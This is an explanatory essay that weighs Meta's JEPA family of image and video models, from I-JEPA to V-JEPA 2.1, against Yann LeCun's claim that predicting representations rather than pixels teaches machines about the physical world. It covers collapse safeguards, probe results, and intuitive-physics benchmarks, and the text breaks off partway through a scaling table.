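# Meta's JEPA models as tests of LeCun's self-supervised learning thesis

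## LeCun's thesis and how a JEPA works

Self-supervised learning trains an AI model without human labels. The training procedure hides part of each example, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of a photograph, and the model has to predict that part from the rest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their training this way. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks machines will also get most of their knowledge of the physical world this way, mainly from video. But he thinks that for images and video, the model should predict an abstract description of the hidden part rather than its pixels. He calls such a model a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist when he proposed the design, built a family of JEPAs between 2023 and 2026, beginning with I-JEPA for images and V-JEPA for video. Their results are the main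 evidence on whether he is right.

### The broad claim and the narrow one

LeCun and his Meta colleague Ishan Misra made the broad case for self-supervised learning in a 2021 Meta AI blog post, *Self-supervised learning*. They write that babies learn mostly by watching, which teaches them that objects persist and fall, and that learner drivers need only about 20 hours of practice because they already know how the world works. Their working hypothesis is that this general knowledge, or common sense, makes up the bulk of human and animal intelligence. They consider self-supervised learning one of the most promising ways to give machines something like common sense, but only one step towards human-level intelligence.

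Their example of success is language, and they explain why vision had lagged. A model that cannot tell whether a missing word is "lion" or "cheetah" can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but it cannot do the same for video because nobody can list every possible frame. The post does not commit to one solution. The image model it highlights, SEER, learned from a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures by a method that groups similar images, and is not a JEPA.

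*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a complete artificial agent built around a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the agent's own actions. The agent plans by trying out actions in the world model and choosing those with the best predicted outcome. The eventual goal is to control a robot this way. The JEPA is LeCun's proposal for building the world model. He also guesses what it would learn from video, and in what order: edges, depth, whole objects, that objects still exist when something blocks the view, and eventually gravity and momentum. He labels this a hypothesis and leaves open how much a machine can learn by watching without acting.

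Language models are strong evidence for the broad claim, and Meta AI (2023) counted them among the achievements of self-supervised learning. They don't support the narrow claim, because a language model predicts the words themselves, which are the counterpart of pixels. Even if JEPAs failed, language models would still be evidence for the broad claim.

### A ball that falls left or right

A small example shows why LeCun wants to avoid pixels. A ball will fall to the left or to the right with equal chance, and a model has to predict one pixel on the left, which will be 1 if the ball lands there and 0 if it does not. If the model outputs g, its expected squared error is

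½(1 − g)² + ½g²

The average squared error is smallest at g = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Guessing 1 or 0 gives an average error of 0.5. The same calculation applies to the matching pixel on the right, so the predicted frame with the lowest average error shows two half-bright balls, a blur that will never occur in the video. LeCun encountered this problem in his 2016 work on video prediction with Mathieu and Couprie.

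A model can instead predict a representation, which is the list of numbers a network computes to describe an input. Here the representation could be a single number, 1 if the ball has fallen and 0 if it is still up. Both outcomes would give 1, so the model could predict it exactly. In real video, the representation should drop details such as the texture of a carpet or the ripples on a pond, which LeCun considers impossible to predict accurately for long with reasonable resources.

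A network that outputs 1 for every frame of every video also has zero error, but it has learned nothing. Researchers call this failure collapse. In this clip, the collapsed and useful representations are both 1. They differ only in clips where the ball stays up, for which the useful representation is 0. Training therefore needs some way to keep the representations of different inputs distinct, as well as to make predictions accurate.

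The representation also omits which side the ball landed on, which anyone trying to catch it needs to know. A representation can therefore be predictable without being useful for a particular task. LeCun acknowledges this problem in his 2022 paper and suggests extra training targets that would steer a JEPA towards information relevant to a class of tasks.

### Encoder, predictor and target encoder

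Training starts by splitting an image or clip into a visible part x and a hidden part y. Three networks then do the work:

- The encoder, f, turns x into a representation.
- The predictor, g, takes that representation together with some side information z, and outputs a predicted representation of y. In Meta's main models z says where the hidden part lies.
- The target encoder, f̄, computes the representation that the predictor should have produced.

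The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the distance between prediction and target:

L = D( g(f(x), z), sg[f̄(y)] )

D can be any measure of distance. I-JEPA uses squared differences (Assran and colleagues, 2023, *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*). For V-JEPA, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues switched to absolute differences because they found training more stable (2024, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*). In both models the target encoder processes the whole input, and the procedure then selects the entries for the hidden part from its output, so each target reflects its surroundings.

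Predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image can teach the encoder to recognize what the image shows. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, gives the example of a picture in which only the hood of a car is visible. The predictor can get the representation of the wheels right only if the encoder's output carries the information that this is a car. Noise in the visible pixels doesn't help predict the wheels, so training does little to make the encoder keep it.

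The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, one of two safeguards against collapse. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Without a safeguard, training could adjust both the prediction and the target, and the easy way to make them match is to make both constant. The stop-gradient prevents the gradient from reaching the target encoder, so training has to move the prediction towards the target.

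The target encoder still has to improve somehow, and this is where the other safeguard comes in. Its weights are an exponential moving average of the encoder's weights:

new f̄ = m · old f̄ + (1 − m) · f

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026), for example, starts with m at 0.996, so each training step initially moves the copy 0.4% of the way towards the current encoder.

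These devices discourage collapse without ruling it out. If the encoder did become constant, the copy would drift to the same constant and the loss would reach zero. Bardes and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why this does not happen in practice. If the predictor is always as good as it can be and the loss uses absolute differences, the predictor outputs the median of the targets that remain possible given the encoder's output. The remaining loss measures how widely those targets spread, so the encoder can reduce it only by capturing more information about the clip. They hypothesize that the slow average keeps the predictor near its best. They adapted the argument from BYOL, an image-learning method that DeepMind published in 2020. Assran and colleagues report only that they found the moving average essential.

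LeCun's 2022 paper favours a more explicit safeguard, VICReg, which adds one penalty to the loss if any entry of the representation varies too little across a batch of examples and another if two entries vary together. A constant representation incurs the first penalty. LeCun and Randall Balestriero later developed SIGReg, which pushes the representations of many inputs towards a bell-shaped distribution spread evenly in all directions. I-JEPA and V-JEPA use neither method, so they test LeCun's architecture with a different safeguard from the one he recommended.

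Since a low loss can mean collapse, researchers test what an encoder has learned in another way. They freeze the encoder and train a probe, a small classifier that gets only the representation as input. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Assran and colleagues use a linear classifier, which can do little more than compute weighted sums of its inputs. If it classifies the objects accurately, the representation contains the information in a form that is easy to read out. In the ball example, a probe could recover whether the ball had fallen, but it would do no better than chance at identifying which side.

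Probes can also recover quantities. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, scale the error so that a value near 0 means accurate recovery and a value near 1 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. All such scores come from probes trained on labels, even though the encoder was trained without them. A stronger probe can also recover information that a weaker one misses, so scores are comparable only when the probes are similarly strong.

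### What Meta's main models leave out

The 2022 design has two parts that the main Meta models lack. One is a latent variable, z, an input that represents whatever cannot be predicted from the visible part. In LeCun's example of a car approaching a fork, z is 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right, so varying z lets the predictor produce both futures. In I-JEPA and V-JEPA, z contains only positions. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that in earlier JEPAs for masked images and video, z never represented a range of possible contents for the hidden region.

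A JEPA without a latent variable makes one prediction per location. If its representation encodes the ball's direction as 0 for left and 1 for right, the prediction that minimises squared error is again 0.5, so the blur is now in the representation instead of the pixels. The model can avoid this only by dropping the distinction, which is fine for ripples on a pond but bad for predicting which way a car will turn at a fork. Giakoumoglou and colleagues restore the latent variable, z, by training one network to infer it from both the visible and hidden parts of the image and another to predict it from the visible part alone. They report varied completions and a usable measure of uncertainty, with representations at least as good as I-JEPA's under matched conditions, although their main benchmark results come from single training runs.

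The hierarchy LeCun proposed is also missing. He wanted JEPAs stacked so that lower levels predict the next moments in detail and higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, as a commuter plans to catch a train without planning each footstep. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of Meta's video model that controls a robot arm, predicts at one time scale. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta's research lab FAIR and academic partners, adds a second, slower predictor to V-JEPA 2-AC, but both predictors share one representation space, so the higher level is no more abstract than the lower.

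Zhang and colleagues, including LeCun, come closer to the original plan by giving each level its own representation. Using probes in a simulated maze with a four-legged walker, they found that the pose of the legs becomes harder to recover at higher levels, while the walker's position stays easy to recover. LeCun predicted this selective forgetting. It appeared where the data contained both fast and slow changes, but hardly at all in the datasets of object manipulation, where the speeds are closer together. This is a small problem for the theory, because its intended uses include robots that handle objects.

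### The rival positions

Builders of generative video models, which produce the frames themselves, can reply to the ball example that a model can sample one future instead of averaging them. A diffusion model, the usual kind, starts from random noise and turns it into an image step by step. One draw of noise gives a sharp picture of a ball on the left, and another gives a sharp picture of a ball on the right. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) treats sampling as a common ingredient of world models because it yields "diverse plausible futures rather than a single deterministic prediction". A sampled pixel has a higher average squared error than a blurred one, 0.5 against 0.25. But such a model is meant to produce each outcome about as often as it really occurs, so it should not produce the blur, which never occurs.

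I think the reply succeeds against the blur argument taken alone.

LeCun partly concedes this point. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture given at Brown University in April, lists diffusion among the ways to sample a latent variable. His remaining objection is that generative models are wasteful, because they have to account for every detail of a frame, while a JEPA can ignore the details that do not matter. Whether the waste is large enough to matter is an empirical question, and companies are betting that it is not. *From language models to world models*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, lists Wayve's GAIA-2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos among the generative models of the physical world.

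Others think models learn better from language. They argue that people have already put the distinctions they care about into words, that captions link those words to pictures, and that a model trained on text can take instructions in text. The JEPA Wiki, an online guide to the field, gives the practical argument that models that predict the next word have scaled up very well and respond to plain-language prompts, while a JEPA by itself generates neither text nor images. On the other side, LeCun argued in 2022 that much of common sense does not appear in any text.

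A more modest view is that JEPA is one method among many. BYOL had already trained a network to predict the representation that a slowly averaged copy of itself computed from a different distorted version of the same picture. Data2vec, another forerunner, predicted the representations of missing patches, and its designers also applied it to speech and text. Assran and colleagues name data2vec among I-JEPA's closest relatives, but claim that I-JEPA is more efficient and learns more meaningful representations. LeCun wrote that earlier researchers had proposed almost all the ideas in his paper. If this view is right, a good result for V-JEPA supports the whole family of methods, and only a comparison within the family can show what the JEPA design adds.

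### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun, now at AMI Labs, has hardened his position. In the April 2026 lecture he advised researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models at all. He asked why systems that write code and win mathematical olympiads cannot clear a dinner table. His explanation is that agents built on language models go straight from situation to action and cannot predict what the action will do.

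LeCun also compared the amount of data that language models and children receive. A large language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about a byte per second, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison fits poorly with his own thesis. Raw bytes include the ripples and carpet textures that a JEPA is supposed to discard, and successive moments of vision are nearly the same. The calculation shows that children receive a lot of input, but not how much of it is worth learning.

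An older argument is that a language model's errors accumulate as its answer gets longer. LeCun (2025), in slides from that September, supposed that each word fragment the model produces has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent, an answer of n fragments is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, the chance of a correct answer is 37% for a thousand fragments and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. He concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

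In November 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported, in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's language model, Claude. He released it that month in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. The formula implies that a language model is very unlikely to produce a long, correct proof. Its weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, since a model that can check its work can also go back and repair it. The proof does less to undermine the rest of LeCun's case, because his April slides already credited AI systems with proving theorems and objected instead to their failure at household tasks such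 as clearing a dinner table.

### Three claims to test

The thesis as a whole is too loose to test in one go, but it contains three claims that experiments can address separately:

1. **Representations are the better thing to predict.** With the same data and comparable networks, an encoder that learns by predicting representations should do better under a probe than one that learns by filling in pixels.
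2. **Video alone teaches physical regularities.** A model that has seen no labels and no text should find it surprising, in the sense of a larger prediction error, when an object vanishes behind a screen or passes through a wall.
3. **The result can be used to plan actions.** A robot should be able to reach a new goal by searching through the model's predictions, as Meta's researchers report in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) after adding 62 hours of robot data.

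## Is it better to predict representations than pixels?

Predicting representations works better than predicting pixels, but by less than Meta's headline comparisons suggest. An encoder trained this way does better when researchers freeze it and test whether a probe can recognize what an image or clip shows. Most of that advantage disappears when they retrain the encoder on labels. In the best-matched video experiment, the advantage on the test of motion was only 0.2 points. Models trained to predict pixels also do well at tasks that depend on detail, such as counting.

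### I-JEPA on photographs

I-JEPA divides a photograph into a grid of small patches. The training procedure picks four target blocks at random, each covering 15–20% of the image, and one context block covering 85–100%. It then removes any context patches that overlap a target, which leaves about a quarter of the image visible on average. The predictor runs once for each target block. The loss sums the squared errors over the patches in each target block, then averages the four totals.

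When Assran and colleagues gave the target encoder only the target block instead of the whole image, accuracy with 1% of the ImageNet labels fell from 67.3% to 56.1%.

The most direct test of LeCun's claim in "Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture" compares two ViT-L models, transformer networks with about 300 million weights each. One was trained to predict representations and the other to predict pixels. With a linear probe trained on 1% of the ImageNet labels, or 12 to 13 pictures per class, the representation model reached 66.9% accuracy and the pixel model 40.7%, even though the pixel model had trained for 800 passes through the data and the representation model for only 500.

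The 26-point gap is large, but a linear probe with very few labels is about the hardest test for a pixel model. In a separate comparison with the same 1% of labels, Assran and colleagues adapted each model in whichever way worked best for it, including retraining the encoder. I-JEPA scored 69.4%, and MAE (masked autoencoder), the standard pixel-reconstruction method, scored 67.1% with a network of the same size. The two comparisons differ in more than the probe, because MAE had also trained for longer and uses a recipe designed for pixels. Still, the 2.3-point gap is probably a better guide to what a practitioner would gain.

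The choice of mask made an even bigger difference than the choice of target. Using a smaller network, Assran and colleagues got 54.2% accuracy with their four target blocks. Hiding one large block gave 20.2%, hiding random patches gave 17.6%, and showing one quadrant of the image while hiding the other three gave 15.5%. Predicting one block of the same kind instead of four cut accuracy to 9.0%. They argue that targets must be large enough to contain meaningful parts of objects, and that the visible part must be informative enough to predict them. LeCun's general argument for predicting representations doesn't specify a mask, so a researcher who tried random patches first might have concluded that the idea didn't work.

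With all the ImageNet labels and a larger network, a linear probe scored 79.3% on I-JEPA and 77.2% on MAE. Assran and colleagues also report that I-JEPA needed less than a tenth of MAE's computation. Their other figures suggest it needed slightly more than a fifth, since I-JEPA trains for roughly a fifth as many steps and each step takes about 7% longer.

Other methods matched or beat I-JEPA on some tests. MAE was better at counting objects in computer-generated scenes, at 90.5% against 86.7%, and the two tied at judging distance. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, I-JEPA beat MAE by 47.6% to 32.9% but lost to iBOT, which scored 57.3%. iBOT learns from randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each picture, a technique called augmentation. It also predicts representations, so its lead doesn't support predicting pixels, but it does weaken I-JEPA's main selling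 point, which is that it doesn't need augmentations.

### Why freezing the encoder hurts pixel models

A pixel-trained encoder has to preserve colour, texture and lighting, because the network that fills in the picture uses them. Its output may also contain the object's category, but in a form that a linear probe cannot separate from everything else. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the encoder on labelled examples, can reorganize that information. When Assran and colleagues fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, MAE scored slightly higher than I-JEPA, 87.8% against 87.1%, although it had trained for more than five times as many passes over the data.

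Accuracy also depends on the probe. Bardes and colleagues compared a probe that averaged V-JEPA's patch representations before classifying them with one that learned how much weight to give each patch. With the same encoder, the second method raised accuracy on Kinetics-400, a set of videos of human actions, from 56.7% to 73.7%.

Whether the fine-tuned or the frozen test is fairer depends on the use. Someone with plenty of labelled bird photographs can fine-tune, and should care little whether the encoder was first trained to predict pixels or representations. LeCun's agent has to compare a predicted situation with a goal directly, without labels, so irrelevant detail in the representations could distort the comparison. The frozen test is closer to what he needs, although recognizing an action is still very different from planning one.

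### Motion and video

Meta's next model, *MC-JEPA* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2023), trained one encoder to learn content and motion at the same time. For content, the encoder learns to give two augmented versions of a photograph similar representations, with VICReg preventing collapse. For motion, a second network estimates how far each pixel moves between two consecutive video frames. Training shifts the first frame's representations by the estimated movement and penalizes any mismatch with the second frame's.

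Learning motion and image content together improved results on both. On KITTI, a set of driving videos, MC-JEPA's average error in estimated movement was 2.67 pixels, compared with 3.01 when the model trained on motion alone. The best specialized method, SMURF, had an error of 2.00. On Pascal VOC, a segmentation test in which a model labels every pixel with a category and the score measures overlap with the correct regions, MC-JEPA's frozen encoder scored 67.1 and VICReg alone scored 60.1. On DAVIS, which tests whether a model can follow objects through a video, MC-JEPA scored 70.5 and VICReg 58.1. But these results don't show whether predicting representations is better than predicting pixels, because MC-JEPA's loss also compares the shifted frame with the real one in pixel space.

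V-JEPA is a much cleaner test. It takes 16-frame clips, each about three seconds long, and divides them into patches of 16 × 16 pixels over two frames. Training hides about 90% of each clip, using either eight smaller blocks or two large ones. Each block stays in the same place throughout the clip, because otherwise the model could recover much of the hidden content from a neighbouring frame. The training set was two million public videos, without labels or text.

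To compare targets, Bardes and colleagues trained two ViT-L networks on the same videos with the same masks and number of steps, and tuned the training settings for each. The results, in percent, were:

| Test | Pixel targets | Representation targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinetics-400, frozen | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Something-Something v2, frozen | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet, frozen | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| Kinetics-400, fine-tuned | 85.4 | 85.6 |

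The improvement that Bardes and colleagues call consistent is large only on Kinetics, where a model can often guess the action from the objects in a single frame. In Something-Something v2, the action depends on how things move, regardless of what they are, and the difference of 0.2 points, reported without error bars, could easily be noise. This weak result on motion is awkward for LeCun, because his case for learning from video depends on what models learn from it about change.

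V-JEPA's lead over published pixel models is larger. On Something-Something v2, it beat VideoMAE, the video version of MAE, by 69.5% to 65.5% with networks of the same size. Since the matched pair barely differed on this test, most of the four points probably come from V-JEPA's data and masks. The lead grows with fewer labels. For a larger pair of networks, it was 6.8 points when the probe had half the labels and 10.5 points when it had 5% of them. This widening lead may be a benefit of predicting representations, but Bardes and colleagues did not repeat the few-label test with the matched pair.

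V-JEPA was also trained to predict the rest of a clip from its start. When it could see only parts of the first six frames during training, its accuracy on Something-Something v2 was 49.8%, compared with 67.4% when it filled in blocks throughout the clip. LeCun's world model is meant to predict the future, but in this test, training on that task produced a worse encoder.

### Apple's frozen target encoder

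In V-JEPA, the target encoder changes as the encoder learns. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether this is necessary. They first trained a target encoder to reconstruct pixels, using V-JEPA's masks. They then froze it and trained a new encoder and predictor to predict its representations of the hidden patches. Freezing the target encoder prevents collapse, because a constant output cannot match fixed targets that vary from clip to clip.

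They compared this method with V-JEPA 2's on the same 3.6 million videos, for the same total number of training steps. With ViT-L networks, the frozen target scored 74.9% on Something-Something v2, and V-JEPA 2's method scored 68.2%. With networks twice as large, the scores were 75.4% and 73.4%. The second gap is probably more representative, because V-JEPA 2's smaller model did unusually badly when trained on these videos. It had scored 73.7% when Meta trained it on the company's own, larger collection.

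This result supports LeCun's case for predicting representations but undermines his explanation of why it works. The new encoders did better than the pixel-trained encoders that supplied their targets, provided those were no larger, which suggests that representations are good things to predict. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because in the main set-up the new encoders also trained for twice as many steps. LeCun's explanation is that the target encoder can learn to drop unpredictable detail. Apple's target encoder had learned to reconstruct pixels and could not adjust to make its targets easier to predict, yet it worked better than Meta's.

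The target encoder in Apple's method did not need to be particularly good. A two-billion-weight model learned better from a 300-million-weight target encoder than from larger ones. The method also fixes a practical problem with JEPAs, whose loss is a poor guide to how good the encoder is. Li and colleagues found that their loss explained about 95% of the variation in accuracy between training checkpoints, so developers can follow progress without repeatedly training probes.

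### When pixels should lose

Making pixel-trained models bigger has not always improved their results on frozen tests. On Something-Something v2, Bardes and colleagues measured 66.2% for a VideoMAE model with 630 million weights, but only 61.2% for its successor, VideoMAEv2, with 1.1 billion. Action recognition may be a poor test of the benefits of scale, however. In *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024), João Carreira and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained masked autoencoders with up to 22 billion weights on video. Performance kept improving with size on spatial tasks such as tracking points and estimating depth and camera movement, which fits with MAE's advantage at counting.

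Training a model to predict pixels can favour the wrong information. Suppose an encoder can store either the background pattern of a picture or the identity of a small object, but not both. If storing the pattern reduces the squared error on the hidden pixels by 100 and storing the object reduces it by one, training will favour the pattern. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Balestriero and LeCun, which found that reconstruction can produce features that are uninformative for perception.

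In *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), Hugues Van Assel and colleagues made the conditions more precise by comparing simplified versions of reconstruction and of methods that match the representations of two views of an input. Both need views that differ in their irrelevant features, so that the model learns to ignore them. When those features are large, matching representations works under a weaker form of this condition. The theory therefore favours matching representations for cluttered natural images, but not for every kind of data. It also implies that the choice of views matters for both approaches, much as the choice of mask did for I-JEPA.

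### LeJEPA and a proof about what it learns

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) removed the stop-gradient and the moving average and relied on SIGReg to prevent collapse. SIGReg reduces each representation in a batch to a single number along each of many random directions, then checks whether the numbers along each direction form a bell curve. LeJEPA trains the encoder to give two views of the same image similar representations, and does not need a predictor.

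A LeJEPA ViT-L scored 77.1% on ImageNet, close to the 77.5% that Assran and colleagues reported for an I-JEPA of the same size, although the two teams trained their probes differently. On other image datasets, LeJEPA beat a larger I-JEPA after a shorter training run. In a small test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, Terver and colleagues got 91.0% with SIGReg and 90.1% with VICReg. SIGReg has only one setting to tune, the weight of the penalty, but accuracy fell to 27.2% when they set it to a hundredth of the best value they tried.

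Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the variables that generated its data. Suppose N independent variables, such as an object's position and the brightness of the light, determine each image through some unknown and possibly complicated process. Each variable follows a bell curve, and the second view comes from slightly changed values:

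z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. If the representations also follow a bell curve in every direction, the best possible encoder outputs the original variables, possibly rotated or reflected as a set.

The proof splits each entry of the representation into a part that is linear in the original variables, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of the entry's variance, its correlation between the two views is

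w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a linear entry has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views, while a quadratic one has only 0.81. Maximizing agreement between the views therefore makes every entry linear. The representation then preserves the distances between situations in the original variables, which planning requires.

Klindt and colleagues also proved the converse: among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, the guarantee holds only if the variables follow a bell curve. They checked the proofs in Lean, taking standard background results as axioms. For a simulated arm with two joints, they recovered the joint angles with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect) when they drew the angles from bell curves, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when they used recordings of the arm carrying out a task. Many important facts are also yes-or-no, such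 as whether a ball has fallen, and these cannot follow a bell curve. Klindt and colleagues reply that the variables relevant to a task are often sums of many small effects, and such sums tend towards a bell curve.

The theorem explains how a method without pixel reconstruction can learn a faithful description of the world, but it does not compare that method with pixel reconstruction. The guarantee also does not depend on SIGReg in particular, since the main proof only requires the entries of the representation to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which VICReg also encourages.

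### The detail that V-JEPA was losing

A JEPA is supposed to discard irrelevant detail, but V-JEPA 2 also lost information about where things were. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's patch representations scored only 22.2 on ADE20K, a segmentation test with many kinds of object. They traced the problem to the loss, which applied only to hidden patches. It didn't require the representation of a visible patch to describe that patch, so the encoder could use that representation to store information about the whole scene.

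They therefore added a loss on the visible patches. This improved segmentation but made recognition much worse, perhaps because the model could reduce the new loss by copying the visible patches. Giving more weight to visible patches near hidden ones helped a little. Applying both losses to three intermediate layers of the encoder as well as its output helped more, and it helped local information reach the final layer.

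| Cumulative change | ADE20K | Something-Something v2 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA 2 recipe | 22.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| Loss on visible patches | 33.8 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
| Loss on intermediate layers | 38.6 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
| More data, larger model, higher resolution | 47.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 |

The intermediate losses restored nearly all the lost accuracy and improved segmentation further. So a model can predict representations and still capture local detail, even though the original recipe did this poorly. But the need for these extra losses shows that a target encoder that learns which information to keep may discard details a robot needs, such as the edges of a cup.

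Mur-Labadia and colleagues compared the final two-billion-weight model, V-JEPA 2.1, with DINOv3, Meta's leading encoder for still images. V-JEPA 2.1 scored higher on motion (77.7% against 71.1% on Something-Something v2) but lower on ADE20K (47.9 against 54.8) and ImageNet (85.5% against 88.1%). Their detailed results give slightly different scores for DINOv3, depending on its size, but these don't change which model scores higher on each test. V-JEPA 2.1 estimated indoor depth about as well as a DINOv3 model more than three times its size.

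DINOv3 also learns by matching representations, so its wins, like iBOT's, are not evidence for predicting pixels. They do show that video has not replaced still images for learning what things look like, even though V-JEPA 2.1's training data included 142 million photographs. Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few cluttered scenes, which would explain the segmentation gap without any fault in the model's design.

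## Does watching video teach a model how the physical world behaves?

Watching video teaches a model some physics. With no labels or text, V-JEPA learned that objects do not vanish, jump from place to place or change shape, and in short, simple clips it detected violations almost perfectly. It showed no clear sign of learning that solid objects can't pass through each other. In longer, more realistic scenes, V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 do only slightly better than chance. Models that generate video also learn some physics, perhaps as much as JEPAs do.

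### Measuring surprise

Psychologists test babies' understanding of physics by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of them impossible, and timing how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA a similar test, called violation of expectation:

1. Take two matched clips. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. In the other, it never reappears.
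2. Give the encoder the first few frames of a short window, usually 16 frames long, and have the predictor output representations of the remaining frames.
3. Compute the representations of the frames that actually followed, and measure their distance from the prediction. This distance is the model's "surprise".
4. Move the window forward two frames and repeat, then average the surprise over the whole clip.
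5. Count the pair as correct if the impossible clip has the higher average.

Random guessing would score 50%. The surprise measure is V-JEPA's training loss, computed with the future part of the video hidden, so the test needs no probe or labelled examples. V-JEPA had not trained on forecasting, because its masks hid the same areas throughout a clip. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the last quarter of each training clip, the scores fell slightly.

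### What V-JEPA learned

The largest V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. To compare individual properties, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on tutorial videos and ran the same test on 20 untrained networks. The untrained networks provide a baseline, since accidental visual cues in some benchmarks let even random weights score above 50%.

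| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects persist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Objects persist when hidden | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Objects persist when hidden | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Objects follow continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Objects follow continuous paths | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
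| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

On GRASP, V-JEPA did not score significantly higher than the untrained networks on solidity (objects can't pass through each other), collision (an object moves when another hits it) or colour constancy. It also failed on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab, partly because those tests depend on details of a container shown in earlier footage, such as whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

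The failures on solidity and collision are more serious, because a robot that handles objects needs to know what happens when they touch. Garrido and colleagues suggest several explanations: the frame rate may be too low, such interactions may be rare in the training videos, or a model may have to act on objects itself to learn about them. The last explanation, if correct, would count against the claim that video alone is enough.

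The 98% also depends on having matched pairs. On IntPhys, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible clips and between 0.56 and 0.57 for possible ones, with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.017 within each group. The two clips in a pair are otherwise identical, so even a small difference in surprise is informative. On the benchmark's private test set, the largest V-JEPA chose the wrong clip in 0.3% of pairs testing whether objects persist. Its error rate rose to 19% when it judged clips one at a time, even using peak surprise, which works better for single clips. People tested in an earlier study did worse on both versions, with error rates of 12.5% and 24%. But a robot sees only one version of events, so the single-clip result is more relevant.

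V-JEPA did not need much video to learn this. A version trained on 128 hours of tutorials still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, although training repeated those hours many times. The kind of video mattered more. When trained only on Something-Something v2, which has about 168 hours of people moving objects around, the model scored close to chance. Random masks badly hurt V-JEPA's action recognition but lowered its IntPhys score by only about five points.

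### Does the prediction have to be of representations?

Garrido and colleagues attribute these results to predicting representations, because the rival models they tested did only slightly better than untrained networks. One was VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels and can be given the same surprise test. The others, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are language models that accept video but output only text, so Garrido and colleagues showed them both clips and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini did not choose in 10–15% of cases, which counted as errors.

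Later results weaken this explanation. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reported IntPhys scores of 98.3% for V-JEPA, 59.4% for VideoMAEv2 and 55.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in line with the earlier findings. But NVIDIA's Cosmos, a generative model trained to predict future frames, scored 85.4%. V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2%, only slightly higher than Cosmos and well below the original V-JEPA.

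Cosmos predicts a compressed version of each frame, but Bordes and colleagues count it as a pixel model because the compression is designed for reproducing the picture. VideoMAEv2's low score may therefore be due more to other features of that model than to its predicting pixels. VideoMAEv2 was trained to fill in gaps, as V-JEPA was, whereas Cosmos was trained on the task that the test measures.

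### Scaling up to V-JEPA 2

Meta's researchers built V-JEPA 2 by scaling up the original method, starting from a network with 300 million weights trained on two million videos. They measured progress by average accuracy on six recognition tasks, using a probe on the frozen encoder. Three of the tasks depend mainly on motion and three on appearance.

| Change | Gain in average accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
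| From 2 million to 22 million samples | 1.0 |
| From 300 million to 1 billion weights | 1.5 |
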